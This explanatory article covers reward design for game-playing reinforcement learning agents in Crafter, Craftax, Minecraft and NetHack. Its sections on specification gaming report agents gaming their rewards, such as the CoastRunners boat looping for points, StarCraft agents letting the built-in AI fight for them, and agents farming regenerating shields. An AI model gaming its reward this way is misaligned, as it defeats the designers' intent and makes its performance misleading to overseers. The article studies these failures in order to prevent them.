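# Designing achievement rewards in games, and reading a reward function from how players behave

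## Achievements, rewards and the designer's goal

An achievement in a video game is a named event that the game records when a player brings it about, such as making a first tool or reaching a certain room. Game designers use achievements to give players goals. Researchers also use them when training computer programs to play games, where an achievement usually carries a reward, a number that the program is trained to maximize. The reward stands in for what the designer wants, such as winning the game or playing it well in general. The designer must choose rewards that lead to the intended play. Someone who sees only the trained program has the opposite task of inferring the rewards from its behaviour.

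### How a player learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the game is in some state, meaning everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including the map, the player's position and belongings, and nearby monsters. The player picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the player receives a number from the reward function, a rule that is either written in code or learned. An episode is one play of the game, from a fresh start to its end or time limit. The policy is the player's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes this rule but not the game.

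What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods count later rewards for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds about 0.37 to the return, and one that arrives 1,000 steps later adds about 0.00004. A designer who sets γ is therefore also deciding how far ahead a reward can usefully lie.

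Many methods work roughly as follows. The policy starts out close to random. The player completes a batch of episodes, and for each action the method adds up the discounted rewards that came afterwards. The method makes the action slightly more likely if that sum is higher than the player usually gets from similar situations, and slightly less likely if it is lower. Over millions of steps the policy drifts toward behavior that earns more reward, and no part of the procedure takes the designer's intent into account.

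### Three games

Most of the examples in this field come from three games. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game for research. The player forages, fights off monsters and makes tools in a world that is newly generated for each episode. The game has 22 achievements, including collecting wood and collecting a diamond. An episode ends when the player's health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

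Minecraft, the commercial three-dimensional game that inspired Crafter, has no set objective, so the MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, set the goal of obtaining a single diamond. In the 2021 round, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), the player acted 20 times a second, and an episode ended when the player obtained a diamond, died or reached 18,000 steps (15 minutes of game time).

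NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, which players call ascending, the hero must go down through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and get back out through several very hard final levels. If the hero dies, the player starts again in a new world. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, added a training interface to the game without changing its rules.

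### Score, achievements, reward and goal

People who write about these games often confuse four things. The score is a number that the game keeps, usually for human players. Achievements are events on a list. The reward is the number that the training procedure uses. The intended goal is what the designer wants, and it doesn't have to appear in the code.

Any of the first three can exist without the others. A single game can have many reward functions. Küttler and colleagues released seven tasks for the same unmodified game, NetHack, including finding a staircase, collecting gold, finding food to eat and raising the in-game score. Achievements also need not come with a reward. Hafner defined two versions of the Crafter test. In one, the player receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, along with a small term for health. In the other, it receives no reward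 from the game, and the achievements serve only to measure what it has learned to do.

Even in the version with rewards, Hafner keeps the training reward separate from the score used to rank players. He computes the score from how often a player unlocks each of the 22 achievements, with extra credit for progress on the rare ones. In his first tests, the learning algorithm Rainbow earned more reward per episode than another, PPO (5.0 against 4.2), but scored slightly lower (4.3% against 4.6%). The margins of error on the rewards overlap, so this is weak evidence that reward and score can diverge, but Hafner warns more generally that a player of limited capacity may raise its reward by perfecting easy achievements while ignoring hard ones.

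The confusion does most harm when a designer treats the score as the goal. For years, researchers who trained players on Atari games used the in-game score as the reward. The same convention led a boat in the racing game CoastRunners to circle for points and never finish the race. Küttler and colleagues point out that expert humans can win NetHack while deliberately keeping their score as low as possible. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes recent work on NetHack that rewards the player for each change in score but measures progress toward winning separately, because a higher score does not always mean more progress.

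### Why designers pay for achievements at all

One alternative is to reward only the intended goal. This would be simple to write for NetHack, since a program can easily detect that a player has ascended. It would also remove one source of trouble, because the reward would no longer be a proxy for the goal.

The objection to rewarding only a distant goal is that the player would never receive the reward. A learning method can only make an action more likely if some episodes return more reward than others, so it can't improve the policy when every episode returns zero. Crafter has 17 actions, so a player choosing at random would produce one particular sequence of ten actions about once in two trillion tries. Many different sequences lead to the same result, so the true odds are much better, but they still fall steeply with each further requirement, and the goals in question take far more than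 ten actions. A diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, a table, coal, iron and wood. The furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

Competition results give some idea of how rarely players reached such goals. In Minecraft, a skilled human needs thousands of steps to obtain a diamond, according to *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a player for the MineRL task. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that no team obtained one in the 2019 competition, although the best reached the last item before it. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 631 submissions over 144 days. In the last phase, the organisers ran each remaining submission on 4,096 episodes. No entry came close to winning, including hand-written programs that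 used extensive expert knowledge of the game, so a reward for ascension alone would have been zero throughout.

Researchers have since found other ways to make rare goals achievable. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how in 2022 a team at OpenAI first trained a Minecraft player to copy human play from online videos, then applied reinforcement learning to tasks such as getting a diamond. But Dharna and colleagues still describe winning NetHack as too rare to supply a usable signal by itself.

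Rewards for achievements give a player something to learn from before it can reach the final goal. In Hafner's tests of Crafter, a random policy collected a return of about 2.1 per episode, against 14.3 for human experts, so even a player that has learned nothing earns a few rewards by accident. Learning can start because these accidents make some episodes score higher than others. Each achievement the player masters then makes the next one easier to reach by chance. The MineRL organisers said they rewarded a series of milestones on the way to the diamond because the full task was so difficult.

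Rarity is only one reason to use a proxy reward, a reward that stands in for the real goal. Another, according to Dharna and colleagues, is that some goals are too hard to state precisely, such as keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. Both reasons arguably apply to Crafter. Its purpose is to test a wide range of abilities, and no single event in the game amounts to having them, so a list of 22 events serves as a proxy.

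### Specification gaming

A player can do well on the proxy while doing badly on the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this reward hacking. The definition doesn't require the player to know what the designer meant, although the word "gaming" suggests a player who knows and chooses to cheat. The methods described above work without that knowledge.

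Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the player obeys the rules of the environment but is rewarded for behaviour that nobody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one, and they rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it was hard, and the arm instead learned to flip it upside down, which also raised the bottom face.

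In the other kind, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment permits something the designer assumed was impossible. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers who contributed accounts to Dharna and colleagues, recalled an early experiment with small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose during training, and his team took this as a sign that the players were learning to fight. The players had instead learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. Outside it, the game's fairly competent built-in opponent program took over and fought the battles for them. The designers wanted to reward winning, but they had not foreseen that another program might do it.

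Distinguishing a flawed reward from a hole in the environment is useful mainly because it shows which of the two to fix. The team in Foerster's account changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. If the team had instead penalized the players for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues remark, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. They find it similarly hard to classify a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, in which the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the plain and also added a penalty for leaving it. The label therefore depends partly on how the designer decides to fix the problem. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating both the reward and the choice of environment as parts of the task specification, so both kinds of flaw are errors in specifying the task.

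Krakovna and colleagues point out that a surprising solution can also be a success. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake, and its designers were delighted because they wanted it to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the flipped block on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. They also note that a better learning algorithm can make matters worse. If the specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may settle for something near the intended behaviour because it misses the loophole that a strong one finds.

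### What the collected cases can support

Most of what researchers know about specification gaming comes from collections of cases. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 by April 2020, partly from earlier lists. Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020 from artificial life and evolutionary computation, fields in which programs improve by mutation and selection. Dharna and colleagues present *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to the Lehman collection, with 26 accounts from across machine learning. Sixteen are new and come at least partly from the scientists involved; the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. Some of the accounts describe plain successes, such as the AlphaGo match.

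These collections show that particular failures can happen, and often how. They also include similar failures under quite different methods, which is decent evidence against blaming any one algorithm. A simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips when its designers removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall. In an earlier experiment with an evolutionary method, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet.

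These collections don't show how often such things happen. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour might seem unsafe, and also approached researchers they knew had a good story. They didn't collect training runs that went as planned, so there is no total to compare the cases with. Adding the collections together would also count some cases more than once, such as the CoastRunners boat. On the other hand, the collections may make such behaviour look rarer than it is, because many cases are only discussed among colleagues. Dharna and colleagues may well be right that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but their method could not have shown otherwise. For a designer, the collections are more useful as a checklist of things to look for than for estimating how likely they are.

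### A small example

The calculations here use a made-up game, because real games are too large to work through by hand. Its outline is based on Crafter, where the player must collect wood, place a table and stand near it to make a wooden pickaxe (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023). An episode lasts 100 steps, and three events give a reward.

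| Event | When it can happen | What it needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather wood | At step 5; the wood then regrows every 5 steps | Nothing | 1 |
| Make a table | After 5 more steps of work | Wood | 1 |
| Make a pickaxe | After 10 more steps of work | The table | 1 |

The designer wants the pickaxe, and cares about the wood and the table only as steps toward it. The rules do not specify a discount factor or whether a second piece of wood earns another reward, so the designer decides both.

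## Choosing which events to reward and how much each is worth

The designer starts by listing achievements and assigning each a reward. In the small example, all three events earn 1, although the designer wants only the pickaxe. Crafter also gives every achievement the same reward. Craftax, a harder game that grew out of Crafter, gives higher rewards for later achievements, as did an OpenAI team that trained an agent to play Minecraft. For NetHack, researchers often used the game's own score.

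### Equal rewards in Crafter

A player in Crafter earns 1 for each new achievement, loses 0.1 for each health point lost, and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. The player has at most 9 health points, so changes in health can lower an episode's total reward by at most 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. Rounding up the undiscounted total therefore gives the number of achievements. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying, but a player that dies misses any reward it might have earned in the rest of the episode.

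The achievements vary widely in difficulty, yet waking up and collecting a diamond both earn a reward of 1. In Hafner's tests, a player that chose its actions at random woke up safely from sleep in 93.6% of episodes, collected a sapling in 50.2% and planted one in 44.6%. Those three events add up to about 1.9 achievements per episode, most of the random player's return of 2.1. Human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, collected a diamond in 12% of their 100 recorded episodes and ate a plant they had grown in 8%.

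Equal rewards still give players more points for progressing further, because many of the achievements depend on one another. Collecting a diamond requires at least eight other achievements, so a player that has one has earned at least 9 points. The designer doesn't have to judge how hard each achievement is. This doesn't help with isolated achievements such as growing a plant, which takes hundreds of steps and leads to little else on the list.

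Hafner also trained DreamerV2, the strongest of his learning algorithms, for 50 million steps. It dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes and blocked arrows with stones. At night it hid from zombies in caves, sometimes digging one itself and closing the entrance. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Most of this earns little or nothing directly, but a player that stays alive has more time to unlock achievements. Hafner gives no counts for these behaviours, so his observations show only that such a simple reward can produce them.

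### Measuring breadth with a separate score

To compute the score by which he ranked players, Hafner took the success rate for each achievement, the percentage of training episodes in which the player unlocked it at least once, and combined the rates as follows:

S = exp[ (1/N) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ] − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, from 0 to 100, and N is 22. The formula adds 1 to each rate so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero, takes the geometric mean, and then subtracts 1 from the result.

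With two achievements, the formula reduces to S = √((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)) − 1. Suppose the achievements are collecting wood and collecting a diamond, each earns a reward of 1, and health is ignored. Three invented players might compare as follows.

| Player | Wood | Diamond | Average reward per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 9.0% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 30.6% |
| C | 80% | 15% | 0.95 | 35.0% |

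A and B earn the same reward, but B's score is more than three times as high. C earns the least reward and has the highest score. This happens because an extra percentage point on any achievement adds 0.01 to the average reward, while its effect on the score is proportional to 1/(1 + sᵢ), where sᵢ is the achievement's success rate in percent. Each point therefore raises the score 91 times as fast at a success rate of 0 as at 90%.

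The same arithmetic helps explain why Rainbow earned more reward than PPO in Hafner's tests but scored slightly lower. Rainbow did better at several easy tasks, such as collecting saplings (97.4% of episodes against PPO's 66.7%) and defeating zombies (39.6% against 2.0%). PPO made a wooden pickaxe more often (21.1% against 4.8%) and sometimes collected coal, which Rainbow almost never did. Those rare successes added almost nothing to PPO's reward but noticeably raised its score. Under the guidelines on *Crafter*'s PyPI page, researchers should report success rates and the score, but not the reward.

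Hafner could not use the score as a reward during play, because it depends on success rates, which can only be measured across many episodes. A designer could approximate it by making each achievement's reward proportional to 1/(1 + sᵢ), where sᵢ is its success rate, and updating the rates during training, but the reward function would then change while the player was learning.

One weakness of the score is that it treats an achievement as hard if the player rarely unlocks it, when the player may have other reasons for not unlocking it. Hafner's human experts planted a sapling in only 24% of episodes, about half as often as the random player. They were surely able to do it but mostly didn't bother, which lowered their score.

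### Recent results on Crafter

In 2021 the best score in Hafner's tests was DreamerV2's 10.0%, against 50.5% for the human experts. Most recent work uses Craftax-Classic, a much faster rewrite of the same game. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, trained a player on it for a million steps, the same number that Hafner allowed. The player earned 72.5% of the maximum return, more than the experts' 65.0%, but its score was 35.6%, still below their 50.5%.

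Part of that disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the two numbers. The return covers only the last 50,000 steps of training, while the score covers every episode, including early ones in which the player had learned almost nothing. The experts had finished practising before anyone recorded them. A score taken at the end of training would be fairer to the player, and the gap would probably shrink.

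With far more training, players given the flat reward unlock nearly every achievement. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO player on Craftax-Classic for a billion steps in less than an hour on one graphics processor. It reached about 90% of the maximum reward and reliably unlocked everything except collecting a diamond and eating a plant. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO player trained for 100 billion steps that still struggles with the same two achievements. After 10 billion steps, that player collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes, about three times the experts' rate.

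A player that never earns either achievement misses only 2 of the 22 points, so the reward gives it little incentive to learn them. Delay probably matters too. A sapling takes hundreds of steps to ripen, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. These results can't distinguish either explanation from the possibility that the achievements are simply difficult.

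Crafter scores are not always comparable. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), which studies players that learn reusable skills, scores each episode by the fraction of the 22 achievements unlocked within 2,000 actions. This is an ordinary average, so, like the reward, it does not favor breadth as the geometric mean does.

### Higher rewards for harder achievements in Craftax

Because PPO had nearly solved Craftax-Classic, Matthews and colleagues built the full Craftax, which adds dungeons, potions and spells taken from NetHack. It has nine floors, and the first is essentially the world of Crafter. They began with a reward of 1 for every achievement, as in Crafter. In early experiments, monsters usually killed the agent soon after it entered the first dungeon, so the agent learned to stay on the surface.

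Avoiding the dungeon was a reasonable response to that reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can expect to earn 2 more points by staying on the surface, while a player who goes down collects the reward for entering the dungeon and then dies. Going down leaves the player a point worse off if entering is worth 1, but a point better off if entering is worth 3. Matthews and colleagues therefore sorted the achievements into four tiers with rising rewards.

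| Tier | Achievements | Reward for each | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | 24% |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | 33% |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | 32% |

The full list has 67 achievements, although the text of *Craftax* gives 65. The rewards for all 67 add up to the stated maximum of 226. As in Crafter, the player can receive each achievement's reward only once per episode, and also gains 0.1 for each health point recovered and loses 0.1 for each one lost.

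With these rewards, players did enter the dungeon. The best player, a version of PPO with memory, went there more often than the others. As it improved, it defeated fewer zombies, because zombies live only on the surface and it was spending its time underground. It gave up rewards of 1 for rewards of 3, as the designers wanted.

A drawback of the tiers is that they roughly follow where an event comes in the game rather than how hard players find it. Matthews and colleagues put all 22 of the original Crafter achievements in the basic tier, including the diamond and the plant. Eating a plant was perhaps the hardest achievement in Crafter, but in Craftax it earns 1 while several easier things underground earn 3. The PPO player with a memory ignored it entirely. E3B, a method that adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the most successful at it, although its total reward was lower.

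The evidence for the tiers is limited. Matthews and colleagues say in one sentence that the flat reward failed, and they publish no figures for it. None of their players made any real progress on the advanced or very advanced achievements, even with memory and ten billion steps of training. The rewards of 5 and 8 were therefore never tested, since a reward that a player never receives can't influence what it learns. At most, the experiments support a reward of 3 for the first steps underground.

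Later players have gone further, but not to the end. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best average at that time was 18% of the maximum. That is about 41 points, roughly what a player would earn from every basic achievement and five intermediate ones. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that no known trained algorithm had got beyond the first four levels. Kim and colleagues' player earned 7.09% of the maximum, or about 16 points, after only a million steps of training.

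### How delay reduces a reward

A larger reward only helps if it is still large by the time discounting has reduced it. With discount factor γ, a reward k times as big makes up for a delay of

ln k / ln(1/γ) steps.

For the PPO tests on Craftax, Matthews and colleagues tried discount factors up to 0.9995 and settled on 0.99. At 0.99, a reward of 8 received about 207 steps from now is worth the same as a reward of 1 now. Successful runs of Craftax take tens of thousands of steps, so no sensible reward for the final boss could influence a player near the start. The designer therefore has to place other achievements along the way, close enough together that the next reward always comes soon enough to influence the player.

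### Working backward from a diamond pickaxe

In 2022, an OpenAI team trained a Minecraft player with the single goal of making a diamond pickaxe in a new world within 10 minutes of game time, or 12,000 steps. Proficient humans usually need more than 20 minutes.

The team built its list by working backward from the diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and two sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, and so on back to the first log. The team also estimated how many of each item a person would gather. The estimate for cobblestone, for example, was 11 pieces, enough for a stone pickaxe (3) and a furnace (8). The team then added coal and torches, which the recipe doesn't strictly need. Coal is a useful fuel, and torches improve visibility and keep enemies from appearing nearby.

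Each item has a base reward that depends on how late a player usually gets it: 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for items that need coal, 4 for items that need iron and 8 for diamond. The team divided this by the number of items it would reward.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
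| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for one |

The division keeps bulk goods from dominating the total reward. If every plank earned 1, twenty planks would earn 20 and the crafting table only 1, so the player might keep making planks and never build the table. The team set no limit on diamonds and diamond pickaxes because it wanted the player to continue after the first success.

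The wood and stone items are worth 8 points in total, coal and torches 4, and the iron items 12. A player that collects everything up to the iron pickaxe has 24 points. Three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40, so a player can earn 60% of the points without collecting any diamonds.

### What the Minecraft player did with the reward

The result depended heavily on what the player could do before reinforcement learning began. A player that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that had first learned to imitate a large collection of online videos reached an average reward of about 13. It learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but it couldn't smelt an iron ingot. That average fits the table well, since the rewards for everything up to iron ore total 12 points without coal and torches and 16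 with them.

The best player had also trained on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning. It averaged about 25 points, just above the 24 for everything up to the iron pickaxe, though some episodes fell short of 24 and a minority went well beyond it. The player made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

Human players with the same goal obtained the three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The trained player did better than they did on the first two items but much worse on the third, which was the one the team wanted. The reward may have contributed to this shortfall, since a player can earn so much before the last step. But the last step was also the hardest, and the published figures don't show whether the reward played a part.

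Some rewards failed to produce the behaviour they were meant to encourage. Five logs would have been enough for every recipe, but the team rewarded up to eight so that the player would have spare wood for fuel or another table. The player rarely collected the extra logs. It also rarely burned coal in the furnace or placed torches, but it could earn the torch reward just by obtaining a torch.

The player probably collected much of the coal and many of the torches. Without them, everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth only 20 points, so diamonds would have to supply the other 5 on average. The player found diamonds in only a fifth of its episodes, so it would have needed about nine in each of those. More likely, it took the coal and torches for the points and had little use for them afterwards.

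No one has shown that the rising tiers were responsible for the success. The team used equal base rewards in preliminary experiments, but it also changed the learning rate and other settings before the main experiments. It did test the effect of a penalty for drifting too far from the behaviour the player had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, even with a well-chosen list of rewards, the player learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. While practising those, it seems to have forgotten the later skills before it could earn any reward for using them.

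### A reward that leads the player away from the next one

The OpenAI team recognised that its reward function was sometimes deceptive, meaning that the quickest way to one reward made the next one harder to reach. In its example, the player has just made a wooden pickaxe. The next items on the list are cobblestone and then a stone pickaxe, which requires a crafting table to make. A good plan is to spend a few seconds picking up the table before digging. But the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down at once and leave the table on the surface.

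Discounting might lead a learner to leave the table behind. With the team's discount factor of γ = 0.999, if picking up the table takes 100 steps (five seconds), the delay reduces the value of the cobblestone by about 10%, or about 0.1 points for the full eleven pieces. Carrying the table makes it much easier to get the stone pickaxe, which is worth another 1 point, with the later tools still to come. Taking the table is therefore the better choice, but a player that has never made a stone pickaxe has no experience of the later reward. In its episodes so far, picking up the table has only delayed the cobblestone, so training makes the player less likely to pick it up.

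The problem here is the order of events. It isn't specification gaming, because the team did want the cobblestone. A designer who works backward from the goal can list the items it requires, but the list doesn't show what the player should still be carrying when it reaches each one. The designer can look for such traps by checking, for each pair of neighbouring rewards, whether the fastest route to the first leaves the player badly placed for the second. Rewarding the player for carrying the table might help, but it would add another proxy that could go wrong.

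A long gap between achievements can do as much damage as a trap. Human players often take more than 10,000 steps to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a diamond's reward of 8/3 is worth only about 0.0001 when it is 10,000 steps away. Even the top tier's base reward of 8 is worth no more than an immediate reward of 1 when it is about 2,080 steps away.

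DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, later learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without tiered rewards or human examples. Its reward resembled Crafter's, giving the player 1 the first time in an episode that it obtained each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. A strong learning algorithm can therefore reach a distant goal with equal rewards in Minecraft too. Comparing DreamerV3 directly with the OpenAI player would be unfair, because DreamerV3 had simpler controls and was aiming for a diamond rather than a diamond pickaxe.

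### Borrowing the game's own score in NetHack

NetHack's designers had already decided how many points each event was worth, so researchers can use the game's score to give frequent rewards without making their own list of events. This is useful when winning is far too rare to be the only reward. But the designers wrote the score for human players, who usually know that the goal is to ascend.

Each new depth the hero reaches in the first twenty levels of the dungeon adds 50 points to the score. Each experience point, which the hero earns mainly by killing monsters, adds 4, and gold also counts. A few kills worth 13 experience points therefore add slightly more than reaching a new depth does, and the hero can make them without meeting the stronger monsters further down.

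In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, Hambro and colleagues found that many high-scoring players stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. This is a sensible way for a weak player to raise its score, and a human who wants to win also benefits from spending some time gaining strength. The score therefore doesn't show whether a player is preparing to descend or will never try.

*Better, Faster, Stronger* takes one of its tasks from BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. BALROG replaces the score with a measure of progress. It uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. It then credits the player with the higher of the two estimates, so killing weak monsters for hours adds little.

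The estimates describe humans, though, and a person who has reached the tenth level has usually built up a hero who can survive there. A program that runs down every staircase can reach the same depth with a hero who is about to die, and would receive the same credit. This is a modest flaw in a measure applied after training, but it would be more serious in a reward, because training would then favour running for the stairs.

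## Deciding how often an achievement pays

The designer must also decide how often to reward the same event. The reward function can reward it every time it happens, until the player reaches a cap, or only the first time in each episode. NetHack's score counts every kill, while Crafter and Craftax reward each achievement once per episode.

### Paying every time

In the small example, wood regrows every 5 steps. Suppose each piece of wood earns 1 point, as do the table and the pickaxe, and the player makes only one table and one pickaxe. A player that gathers wood for all 100 steps collects 20 pieces and earns 20 points. A player that makes the pickaxe gathers wood at step 5, finishes the table at step 10 and finishes the pickaxe at step 20, for 3 points. It then gathers 16 more pieces of wood, for a total of 19. Ignoring the pickaxe earns more, so training will tend to make the player stop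 making it, even if it already knows how.

The table and the pickaxe take 15 steps and earn 2 points. In the same time, the player could have gathered three pieces of wood for 3 points. If the pickaxe earned p points instead of 1, the second plan would total 18 + p, so p would have to be more than 2 for that plan to beat gathering wood. Discounting raises this threshold because the pickaxe's reward arrives only at the end of the 15 steps. The condition becomes p > 1 + 1/γ⁵, which is about 2.05 for γ = 0.99 and 2.69 for γ = 0.9.

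A higher reward may only change which achievement the player repeats. Suppose every pickaxe also earns a reward, and the player can make another at the same table in 10 steps. Once a pickaxe earns more than 2 points, making another is better than gathering two pieces of wood. With a reward of 3, the best plan is to make nine pickaxes, for a total of 29 points, although the designer wanted only one.

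### When a repeating reward beats finishing

In this example the player can go back to the wood after making the pickaxe, so it loses only the wood it would have gathered in the meantime. In general, if a loop earns c every k steps and a detour takes n steps, the detour must earn more than about c × n/k to be worth taking, ignoring discounting and regardless of the episode's length.

Some goals end the episode, as obtaining the diamond did in the MineRL competition. A player who reaches such a goal gives up all the reward available from the loop in the remaining time. If making the pickaxe ended the episode in the small example, its reward would have to be more than 18 to make up for that loss.

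In a game without a time limit, discounting keeps the value of the loop finite:

cγᵏ + cγ²ᵏ + cγ³ᵏ + … = cγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ).

If finishing earns F after n steps and ends the episode, looping is better whenever

cγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ) > Fγⁿ.

If a time limit leaves room for only m repeats, the left side is multiplied by 1 − γᵐᵏ.

Suppose wood earns 1 every 5 steps and the finish is 20 steps away. With γ = 0.99, collecting wood forever is worth 19.4, so finishing must earn more than 23.7. With γ = 0.999, the wood is worth about 199 and finishing must earn more than 203. A high discount factor makes distant goals count, but it also raises the reward needed for finishing. Lowering it helps only up to a point, because it shrinks the value of the final reward too. The required reward is lowest at γ ≈ 0.944, where finishing must still earn about 9.5 times as much as a piece of wood.

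The condition assumes the player knows what both plans earn. A real learner usually discovers the loop first and may never have finished, so it can get stuck in it even when finishing would earn more.

### The boat in CoastRunners

The best-known loop comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game, and most people take its goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

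The trained player found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each turn to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

OpenAI doesn't give the value of a target or the time it takes to reappear, so we can't put numbers into the loop condition. It also doesn't report how many times the team trained the player or who the human players were. The post is good evidence that the loop existed and scored well, but the 20% figure comes from one experiment.

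CoastRunners was a web game, although Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game. They point out that the player would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems reasonable, but it can encourage circling if the items come back. A designer therefore has to check what the game restores, and how quickly, as well as what the reward function rewards.

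Rewarding each target only once per race would have removed this loop. OpenAI instead proposed broader remedies: imitating human players, asking people to judge the player's behaviour, or learning from many similar games what a sensible reward would be. It did not report testing any of them on CoastRunners, and it warned that a reward learned from other games could itself be wrong. For example, a player trained on racing games where leaving the road matters little might wrongly treat it as harmless in a game where it matters more.

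### StarCraft shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small StarCraft II battles. A separate learning player controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the other side. The intended goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the players share a reward of 1 for each point of damage they do, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. The benchmark then scales these numbers so that a team's maximum total reward per battle is around 20.

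The reward for damage had no limit when the enemies were Protoss, one of the game's three races, because Protoss units have shields as well as health. Shields absorb damage before health does and regenerate if nobody attacks the unit for a while, and damage to them also earned rewards. The other rewards were limited, since a unit has a fixed amount of health, an enemy dies only once, and a team can win a battle only once. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the benchmark, notes that regeneration can push the return above the supposed maximum of 20.

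Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the trained players learned to exploit this. When they could have eliminated a Protoss unit, they let its shields recover and then damaged it again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same behaviour with another learning algorithm. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, faced five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. After brief training, the Stalkers won almost every time. Later their average return rose quickly, while their win rate fell and became unstable. The return and win-rate curves are only indirect evidence that the Stalkers were keeping enemies alive. But the battle suits this exploit, because the Stalkers can win only by shooting and running away, and the Zealots' shields can recover while the Stalkers run.

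The loop condition gives a rough idea of when stalling is worthwhile. The last kill and the victory together earn 210 points before scaling. Both teams of researchers used γ = 0.99, so delaying those points by one step reduces their discounted value by about 2.1. Players that can do more than 2.1 points of damage per step to regrown shields, on average, gain by waiting. Their best strategy is to wait until just before the time limit and then win, which earns both the damage points and the 210 points. But running out of time counts as a defeat, so players that wait slightly too long lose the battle, which may be why the win rate became unstable.

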